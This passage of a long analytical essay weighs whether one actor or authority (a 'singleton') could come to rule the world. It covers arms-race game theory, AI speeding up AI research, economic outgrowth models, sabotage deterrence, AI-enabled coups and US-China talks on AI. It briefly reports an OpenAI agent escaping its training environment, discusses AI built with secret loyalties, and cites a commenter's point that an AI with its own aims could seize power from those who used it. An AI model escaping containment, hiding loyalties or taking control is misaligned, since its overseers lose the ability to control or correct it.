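Loose alliances have sometimes become binding, as the American states' did in 1789, and Carneiro came to believe that many chiefdoms began as temporary wartime alliances. A defender of the list could therefore say that an international body might be an early stage of something stronger. But the Hanseatic League lasted for centuries without becoming a state, and Bostrom gives no reason to think that leagues usually become states.

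### An arms race that both sides want to stop

Bostrom's second reason is that independent powers may be unable to solve some problems. Arms races are the most familiar example. He also worries about a race to colonize space, which would, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, burn up much of the available resources. Competition might also favour traits that lead to a terrible future, in which case a singleton could change what competition rewards. Finally, one group might gain a decisive lead and take nearly everything for itself. That group might form its own singleton, and Bostrom thinks one created by agreement beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

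The arms race is the easiest to work through. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm, and A values the results as follows (B's values mirror them):

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| A arms | 4 | 1 |

A gets 1 more by arming, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if neither armed.

A common authority could solve this by imposing a penalty of 2 on any state that arms. Arming would then give A 2 if B held back and –1 if B armed, so A would do better to hold back in either case. If the authority cost each state 0.5 to run, each would end up with 2.5 instead of 1.

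A and B may still fail to create this authority. One obstacle is Kavka's problem of who disarms first. Another is that an authority able to punish a great power could also be used against it. Suppose A assigns a value of –10 to living under an authority that its enemies have captured. A will agree only if it thinks the chance of capture is below 12 percent. B has to make the same judgement about its own enemies, who may include A. Both could refuse an authority that would have treated them fairly.

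A would accept a higher risk of capture if the arms race became more dangerous. If new weapons lowered the value of the race from 1 to –5, and facing an armed rival without weapons were worse still, A would accept a risk of up to 60 percent. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow in roughly this way.

But states can sometimes stop an arms race without any authority above them. Suppose the choice in the original game recurs every year, and each state arms permanently if it catches the other arming. Cheating then gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint is better for any government that values next year at least a third as much as this year. If cheating stays hidden for ten years, the government must value each year at least about 90 percent as much as the one before. If secret arming lets the cheater win outright, the threat of later punishment won't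 deter it. Independent states can therefore limit weapons that are slow to build and easy to see. The case for a singleton is much stronger for weapons that a state could develop secretly and use decisively, which is the kind Bostrom had in mind when he wrote about nanotechnology.

### What states agreed to after catastrophes

Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could speed up the formation of a singleton, and he cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both followed world wars. Wright similarly predicted in 2003 that a nuclear explosion or a huge bioterrorist attack would convert even some hardened opponents of multilateral action. He added that the policing people accepted afterwards might be severe.

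The two world wars support the idea that disasters make governments more willing to build international bodies, but they give less support to the idea that governments will then accept a higher authority. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Germany, Japan and Italy left it in the 1930s. The founders of the UN kept the great powers in by giving five of them a veto over action by the Security Council. The strongest states insisted on this protection even though tens of millions of people had just died in the war.

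The response to Covid-19 was similar. The pandemic killed millions of people, and in 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement. It explicitly gives the organization's secretariat no authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. A nuclear war might persuade governments to go further, but it might also leave them less able to organize anything.

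Bostrom concedes that people might resist a singleton, perhaps successfully, if the drawbacks and risks of creating one outweighed the benefits. One such risk is that some powers would try to impose a singleton on others, leading to war. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Bertrand Russell once argued that nuclear weapons made a world government immediately necessary, and that the only way to get one was to wage war on the Soviet Union.

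A singleton could also turn out badly. When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of these remedies would work under a bad singleton, and Bostrom compares the situation to having all one's eggs in one basket. *Singleton*, a forum post on one world government, likewise argues that a single government would reduce most of the largest dangers to humanity, but that a stable global tyranny would itself be one of them.

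His concession covers only "enlightened" resistance, by people who correctly judge that a singleton would do more harm than good. In the arms-race game, states could block a singleton that would help everyone, because they distrust each other or because each wants control. Governments have rarely needed such a reason to keep their independence, so resistance is probably a bigger obstacle than he allows.

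### How much the word "singleton" covers

A world government is only one way the hypothesis could come true. Bostrom would also count a world in which all advanced cultures accepted fundamentally the same values, even if no institution ruled them. Pablo, Leo and MichaelA (2021), in an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that humanity would need only to "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

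This makes the forecast easier to satisfy. Someone might give a 20 percent chance to a world government, 20 percent to rule by a single machine, and 15 percent to a convergence of values. If these are separate outcomes, the total is 55 percent, and that person should agree with Bostrom that a singleton is more likely than not, while still thinking a world government unlikely. His forecast is therefore weak evidence for Carneiro and Wendt's conclusion that a world state will form.

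The breadth of Bostrom's concept also weakens some objections. Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024) calls it unlikely that everyone will agree on one order. But only the route through shared values requires anything close to universal agreement, which a conqueror or a dominant machine would not need.

Shared values may not be enough to produce coordination, however. Kant tells a joke about King Francis I of France, who said that he and Charles V wanted the same thing, Milan. Two governments that both put their own nation first have the same values in one sense and are rivals for that reason. To coordinate, they would have to want the same outcome for the whole world, and even then they could disagree about how to get it. It is also hard to see how shared values could control taxation and territory, as Bostrom's definition requires, unless people built institutions to apply them.

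Bostrom's other unusual case, a moral code whose followers favour one another, has a rough parallel in world trade. Members of the 1947 trade agreement that later became the WTO gave each other better terms than they gave outsiders. This gave outsiders a reason to join, and membership grew from 23 to 166. But the code worked only while its largest members kept to it. Froman reports that governments are now abandoning its central rule, that members must treat one another equally except under free-trade agreements. A self-enforcing code can therefore spread widely and still fail when a powerful member thinks it can do better alone.

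### Settling space

The hypothesis covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so independent space colonies could keep it from coming true even if one government ruled the planet.

Distance would make colonies hard to govern. Relay stations helped Persia hold a large empire together, but messages between stars would take far longer than messages within any ancient empire. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so anyone on Earth who sent a question there would wait more than eight years for an answer. If a colony there rebelled, the news would take 4.2 years to reach Earth and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive, giving the rebels about 46 years to prepare.

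*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why we see no alien civilizations, leaves open whether settlers could defend the regions they colonize and whether an interstellar invasion would be practical. Independent colonies could last indefinitely if defence is easy, but if attack is easy, one power might conquer the others, or all of them might live in constant danger.

Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. The most distant colonies could therefore be separate singletons, but colonies around nearby stars would be close enough to affect each other and too far apart for ordinary government. Bostrom's definition is broad enough that colonies run by copies of one machine, or by people committed to the same detailed code, might count as a single agency even without central orders. But copies can change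 over thousands of years, and no central authority would be close enough to correct them quickly.

A singleton probably has to form before independent colonies spread, or at least before they can resist it. Settlement raises x in the formula s / (s + x), so a singleton that is expected "eventually" may have to form within the next few centuries.

Some writers expect space to have the opposite effect. Crawford (2019), in *Widening Perspectives*, favours a federal world government and thinks that space exploration and the study of history on a cosmic scale would help people develop the common identity such a government needs. He had suggested in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) that world government and space exploration would strengthen each other, because a united world would spend less on armies and more on space, and seeing the Earth as one small planet would make a global government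 seem more legitimate.

There is little sign so far that space exploration encourages unity. People have had photographs of the whole Earth since the 1960s, yet the United States and China now run rival programmes to land people on the Moon. Exploration might still encourage unity while everyone lives on Earth, but permanent settlement of space might undo it later.

### Bostrom's later statements

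Bostrom's recent proposals rely much less on a single authority. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) tentatively favours letting companies control the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. People and governments worldwide could buy shares in these companies, which would operate under rules set by the host country. Rival powers would then have something to gain from each other's success. He notes that this is fairly close to how things already work.

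Bostrom finds a project run by the United Nations more inclusive, but he doubts that those now in power would accept it or that it could move fast enough. This is a problem for his coordination argument, because a desirable global authority can still offer too little to the states that would have to create it. He takes no position on whether there should be one leading company or several. If there were only one, governments might deliberately help it gain a large lead, which could make a singleton more likely.

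Bostrom's preference for shared ownership is consistent with expecting a singleton. A person can expect one and still want power to be widely spread while it forms, or want to prevent a bad one. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he said that more cooperation between the major powers would probably be better, and suggested cross-investment as a partial form of it. Asked which belief he had become less confident about, he said that AI systems had stayed at a roughly human level for longer than he once assumed, and had turned out to be more like people. He did not mention the singleton hypothesis.

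## Whether advanced AI could give one actor a lasting lead

A singleton could also form without a long historical trend behind it. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its better technology to keep everyone else from catching up, especially in the fields that mattered most for its security. The process might take only a few years, even if it started in a world with nearly 200 states.

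Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made a lead in AI the best-known route to a singleton. He called the advantage needed a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). He thought much depended on how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The first project to get there would probably have no rival at the same stage if this took days, but many if it took decades. In 2026 he said that AI had stayed near the human level for longer than he once assumed, which makes the fastest transition look less likely.

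Advanced AI could give one actor a lasting lead by speeding up research on AI, so that a developer that is slightly ahead gets further ahead. That developer, or its government, could then turn its better AI into greater wealth or military power and use this power to stop rivals from catching up.

A leader can fail at the last step even after completing the others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It had few bombs for most of that time, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme, which was getting help from spies inside the American one.

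### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the first step comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Faster growth in computing power did not account for the speedup. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

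The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

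Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) within a year. This result depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds, and a single doubling in the pace of research is consistent with three different patterns. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into the following year. If every doubling took a year, research would run at eight times its original pace after three years, which is very fast but not explosive. If new ideas became harder to find, each doubling would take longer than the last.

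### Why a widening gap can still be a short lead

Faster research does not by itself lengthen the leader's head start, but it lets the leader make more progress during it. Imagine two developers, A and B, that follow the same path, with B three months behind. Research goes at its normal pace until a developer's AI can do most of the work, and then goes ten times as fast. A reaches this point first, and in the three months before B does, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the normal pace.

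The gap in ability is now ten times as large, but B is still only three months behind, so in three months B will be able to do everything A can do today. The feedback has made A's advantage much larger without making it last longer.

A's lead is therefore decisive only if A can use those three months to slow B down or to do something B can't undo. A might, for example, buy up most of the available chips or break into B's computers. But if B copies A's methods, the lead will shrink.

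### Turning better AI into most of the world's output

The economic version of the third step needs no aggression against other countries. As an illustration, take a country with 25 percent of world output, which is about the American share today. Assume that AI lets it grow 30 percent a year while everyone else grows 3 percent. If s is its share after t years,

s / (1 − s) = (0.25 / 0.75) × (1.30 / 1.03)ᵗ

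The country's share of world output passes half after a little under five years and reaches 90 percent after about 14. If rivals get the same technology after two years and then grow just as fast, its share stops rising at about 35 percent.

| Length of the lead | Share if the leader grows 30% a year | Share if it grows 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 45% |
| 5 years | 52% | 75% |
| 10 years | 77% | 96% |
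| 14 years | 90% | 99% |

How long the lead lasts matters as much as how large it is. Four years at 30 percent would give the leader about 46 percent of world output, almost the same as two years at 60 percent.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* sets its threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 percent a year for the whole world economy, and notes that output per person in the most advanced countries has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up by much.

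Forethought also describes how a country could pull away even if its rivals had the same AI. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and so on. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. The essay models this with the equation

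Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and k is 0.0005, so that they begin by growing 3 and 2 percent a year. The larger bloc has 69 percent of the total after 20 years and 86 percent after 30. Its output would become infinite shortly after year 33, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only the period before raw materials or some other limit slows growth down.

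In this model, a country with a quarter of world output would lose, because the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader has to start with more than half. Forethought thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25 percent, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring it to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

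Britain's industrial lead offers little support for the idea that one actor could stay ahead for long. Britain barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater nevertheless left for the United States in 1789, having memorized the design of the latest spinning machines. By 1900 the American economy was much larger than the British one, and Germany was a serious industrial rival. Britain acquired a huge empire while it was ahead, but it never came close to ruling the other great powers.

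A leader in AI might keep other countries from catching up, as they did with Britain, by claiming resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology eventually stops improving, the countries behind will catch up, unless the leader has by then taken most of the solar system's resources. Forethought thinks a temporary lead could become permanent this way. But other countries would foresee this and have strong reason to claim a share while they could.

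A country with 90 percent of world output would still be vulnerable to a rival's nuclear missiles. It would also have to find a way to disable or intercept them, or persuade their owners to accept its supremacy.

### Copying, trade and chips

Forethought considers copying the most serious objection to its own argument. The leader has to make discoveries that others can then adopt. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even a public announcement can help rivals by showing them what is possible. A company that sells access to its AI also lets customers train their own models on its output, which is called distillation.

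Trade spreads technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by selling their AI's advice abroad. In Forethought's example, American AI systems instruct German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build the next generation there.

To prevent this, a government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes nearly the opposite policy, which seeks American dominance in AI partly through technology exports. Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they would also spread the technology that a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to keep to itself.

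Copying the leader might become harder once AI does the research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter argues that few or no people would then know the important secrets, leaving fewer people to leak them and no place for human spies. The commenter thinks that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about human leaks is reasonable, but an AI model is a set of files, and a thief who copied them would get all the leader's AI researchers at once, though running them would still take a lot of chips.

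Those chips are a bottleneck for everyone because no country can make advanced ones alone. American companies depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. A leading country might accept this if growth were fast enough to make up the loss quickly, or it might withdraw from trade gradually.

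This dependence currently hurts China more than the United States. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China is also more exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), although trade data suggest that smugglers brought in about $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. China has been reducing its dependence. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes how the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without chips from the American company Nvidia. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which would help it if energy became scarcer than chips.

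The supply chain therefore favours a group of allies over any single country. Forethought points out that if countries with 51 percent of the world economy can outgrow the rest, a little over half of that group could later outgrow its other members. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join the group at all. A shared ideology or a binding promise could reassure them, but an ally such as the Netherlands would give up its best bargaining position in return.

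### How close the leaders are in late 2026

The leading companies' best models are close in ability. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* listed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at 169 and Google's at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. Epoch AI had found earlier in the year that models eight points behind were about four months behind. At that rate, Anthropic's five-point lead over the previous record was equivalent to two or three months.

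Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been four to 14 months behind, seven on average. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

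The lead had shrunk but not disappeared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best public American models had first reached the scores of various open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was 177.

Other sources report smaller or larger gaps because they measure different things. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 percent, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls it almost completely closed. But a small difference in scores can represent months of work. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. The cybersecurity gap matters more for a decisive lead than the general average does, because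 cyberattacks are one way to hold a rival back.

These figures compare public models, and the companies may have much better unreleased ones. They also measure only past gaps, and future ones may be larger. American developers have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and once AI does most of the research, computing power will determine how many AI researchers a developer can run. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

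Even nine months is short compared with the times in the growth example. If a country with a quarter of world output grew 30 percent a year for three months before the others caught up, its share would rise from 25 to about 26 percent. After nine months it would be about 28 percent. To reach half of world output in three months, the country would have to triple its production while output elsewhere stayed the same. The present gaps could produce a decisive lead only if AI changed the economy or the military balance far faster than that example assumes, or if the leader used those months to cripple its rivals.

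It would also have to cripple many rivals. Gul describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so the failure of one or two would not remove China from the race. Open-weight models spread dangerous abilities further. In tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

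### Threats to sabotage a rival

Countries that can't catch up may still be able to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate others through AI, a situation they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed about to succeed, they argued, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and eventually by bombing its data centres.

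Sabotage is a kind of balancing that has a major advantage over building a rival system, because delaying the leader by three months is enough to remove a three-month lead. Large data centres are easier targets than missile submarines, since they stay in one place and need enormous amounts of electricity.

Knowing when to strike is much harder. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't observe each other's progress reliably enough for such a system to work. A better algorithm, for example, may leave no sign that a satellite could detect. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organization RAND also questioned the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, but a government that sabotages an AI project has to act before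 its rival succeeds, based on a guess about what the rival will achieve.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose a government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. It thinks sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival and a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. Sabotage is then worth the risk only if the government puts the rival's chance of dominating without it above 40 percent. If the rival spreads its work over many hidden sites, so that sabotage has only a one in six chance of stopping it, sabotage is not worth the risk even if the rival would otherwise be certain to dominate.

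The threat of attack is strongest against a project that is large, visible and obviously close to success. It also gives ambitious governments a reason to hide their work, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. The threat probably makes a quiet, uncontested rise to dominance harder, but it can't guarantee that nobody will try.

### Who would hold the lead

The discussion so far has mostly treated the leader as a country. A country can tax, raise armies and forbid exports, advantages that no company has. But its companies compete with each other and its politicians disagree, so it may never pursue a single plan for outgrowing the rest of the world. Many Americans would also object to making other democracies poorer just to dominate them.

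A company would find it easier to stick to a plan, but it would start with far less capital. Forethought estimates that the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a company started with $1 trillion of capital and had the best AI to itself for nine months. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would end with $512 trillion. If its capital doubled only once a year, as the essay estimated for the period soon after AI could do all human work, it would end with $1.7 trillion. The author later added that faster doubling looked more plausible after a burst of progress in AI software. The company's government would also have strong reasons to step in long before the ninth month, and if it took over the company, the winner would be a state.

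A small group might instead take over a state. Coups have always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI could replace these people and be loyal to a single leader. Its developers could also give it secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves. The essay considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters. Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) distinguishes three ways to stage a coup: turning an existing army against the government, building a private one, and using an elected office to dismantle the checks on it.

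Such a coup would give the group control of one country. The group would become a singleton only if that country also had a decisive lead over the others or could get one. But the two dangers reinforce each other. A group that had automated the government could forbid exports that a democracy would allow, which would remove the main obstacle to the country outgrowing the others.

The AI itself might also gain the lasting lead. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take control from them. The same risk applies to a government or company that relied on AI to dominate its rivals.

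Any of these winners might form a singleton, but hardly any would create a world state at first, because most of their subjects would not regard their rule as legitimate.

### A true forecast and a correct explanation

If one actor came to rule the world through AI, that would not by itself show that Carneiro's and Wendt's arguments were right, though people would naturally take it that way. A forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to the argument for it. If a doctor predicts that a patient will die within a year because of heart disease, and a lorry kills the patient in March, the patient did die within the year, but the death is no evidence about the patient's heart.

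A singleton in 2040, for example, would match the fitted curves poorly, since Taagepera thought a world state highly unlikely before about 2600. The number of states might stay near 200 until the last few years before the singleton and then become meaningless. The predicted outcome would have come about centuries early and without following the trend.

Carneiro's theory of competition might hold up better than his curve. The theory depends on one competitor gaining a lasting advantage, which nuclear weapons seemed to have ruled out. If a large bloc outgrew the others because larger economies grew faster, the result would be quite like his competitive exclusion, but without the wars. But if a fairly small country or a company won by making one discovery first, its size would have mattered little. Past conquests and mergers might still have helped by creating economies large enough to pay for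 the research, though companies that sell worldwide can raise a lot of money without a larger state's backing.

Wendt expected resistance to force any world conqueror to grant the conquered equal standing or lose the empire. A ruler whose machines did the policing and the work would depend much less on anyone's cooperation. Such a ruler might still grant equal rights out of conviction. The result could be a world state by Wendt's definition, but the struggle for recognition would not have forced it. A ruler who gave way because resistance had made unequal rule too hard to sustain would be evidence for Wendt's view.

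The distinction matters less to Bostrom's argument, since he listed a technological lead and the historical trend as separate reasons. A singleton formed through AI would confirm his forecast and the first reason, but it wouldn't affect the second. If the leading developers instead stay within months of each other until the technology matures, one of the quickest routes to a singleton will be closed, and the case for the slower routes will be unchanged.

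## Whether advanced AI makes worldwide rule easier to agree on, run and keep

Even if nobody gets far enough ahead in AI to rule everyone else, governments might put the technology under a common authority because it endangers them all. AI would then be the kind of shared threat that Wright hoped global warming and terrorism would be.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In mid-September 2026, after the heads of several large AI companies had called for slower development, Donald Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he wrote, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Later that month he met Xi Jinping, and the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel to defuse serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super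 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The obvious model is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which made misunderstandings less likely but did not limit what either government could build.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the new agreement would work, and the US was tightening its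 ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Four days before Trump's remark, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

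Other governments are trying to bring more countries into an agreement on AI. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a deal that year to keep AI working for humanity's benefit (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on this but needs the United States and China on board. Even if both joined, a G20 declaration would not be legally binding, and the G20 has no permanent staff.

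Some binding rules do exist. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it leaves out national defence and provides no inspectors who could enter a company. The European Union's AI Act gives much stronger powers to the European Commission, which can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and order the model off the European market. The Act doesn't cover military AI either, and a developer willing to give up European customers could ignore much of it.

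### Limits that companies would set for themselves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

For a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

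perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in eight would improve the perplexity to 8. (Models actually predict fragments of words, called tokens.) Perplexity is the exponential of the "pretraining loss", so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and a cap on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its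 attempts at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same. Companies held at the limit could also use the time to find better ways to train, and then move faster when it loosened.

Enforcement is a bigger problem than the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that OpenAI's post did not propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right if a company only has to satisfy itself that its safeguards work, but the criticism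 is a little harsh if the company has to prove this to somebody else, because it then does face a limit.

Companies have sometimes restrained their AI development without any outside authority making them do so. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. But the pause shows why companies want common rules, because a cautious company falls behind if its rivals carry on.

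Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators could expose a violation but not stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore wants legislation too. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposed principles include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would give more power to national governments, which already have a monopoly on force, and none to a body above them.

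### What a transfer of sovereignty would add

An agreement among companies, a treaty and a world authority can all impose the same limit on AI, but they differ in what happens when somebody breaks it.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What happens to a violator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limits among companies | The companies, perhaps with invited evaluators | It loses the trust of the others | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
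| Understanding between governments | Each government, by its own means | The other side may stop complying | Trump and Xi on military AI |
| Treaty with inspectors | An international body | Other states decide whether to act | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Transfer of sovereignty | A common authority | The authority compels it to comply | None for AI |

A state can usually leave the first three arrangements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. The Baruch Plan of 1946 came much closer to a real transfer of power. It would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere and prevented any great power from vetoing the punishment of violators. None of the proposals made for AI in the autumn of 2026 goes nearly that far.

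One obstacle to agreeing on a worldwide authority over AI is that governments disagree about the size of the danger. If a government counts winning the AI race as a gain of 10 and losing control of the winning system as a loss of 100, racing seems worthwhile as long as it puts the chance of losing control below about 9 percent. A government that estimates 2 percent will therefore refuse an authority that one estimating 30 percent badly wants. An uncontrollable AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, endangers the country that built it even if no enemy attacks, so the more worried government might hold back even without an agreement. It needs one mainly because its rival may go ahead.

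The agreement would not need many members, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. Their governments could restrain most of the leading developers by regulating companies on their own soil and checking on each other. The better this worked, the less reason anyone would have to create a world authority. But if dangerous systems became cheap enough to train anywhere, inspectors would need access to every country, and the case for a world authority would be much stronger.

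Even then, governments would have a reason to refuse. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that proposes the limits, also says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. AI makes a common authority more useful, but it also gives a great power more to lose by surrendering control. So far, fear of AI has produced talks, a communication channel and promises. These are real changes since September, but they leave every government as sovereign as before.

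### The cost of governing eight billion people

A world state would have to know roughly what was happening everywhere, deal with its citizens in their own languages, tax them, and sometimes use force against them. Ancient empires were bad at most of this over long distances, so they left much to local rulers.

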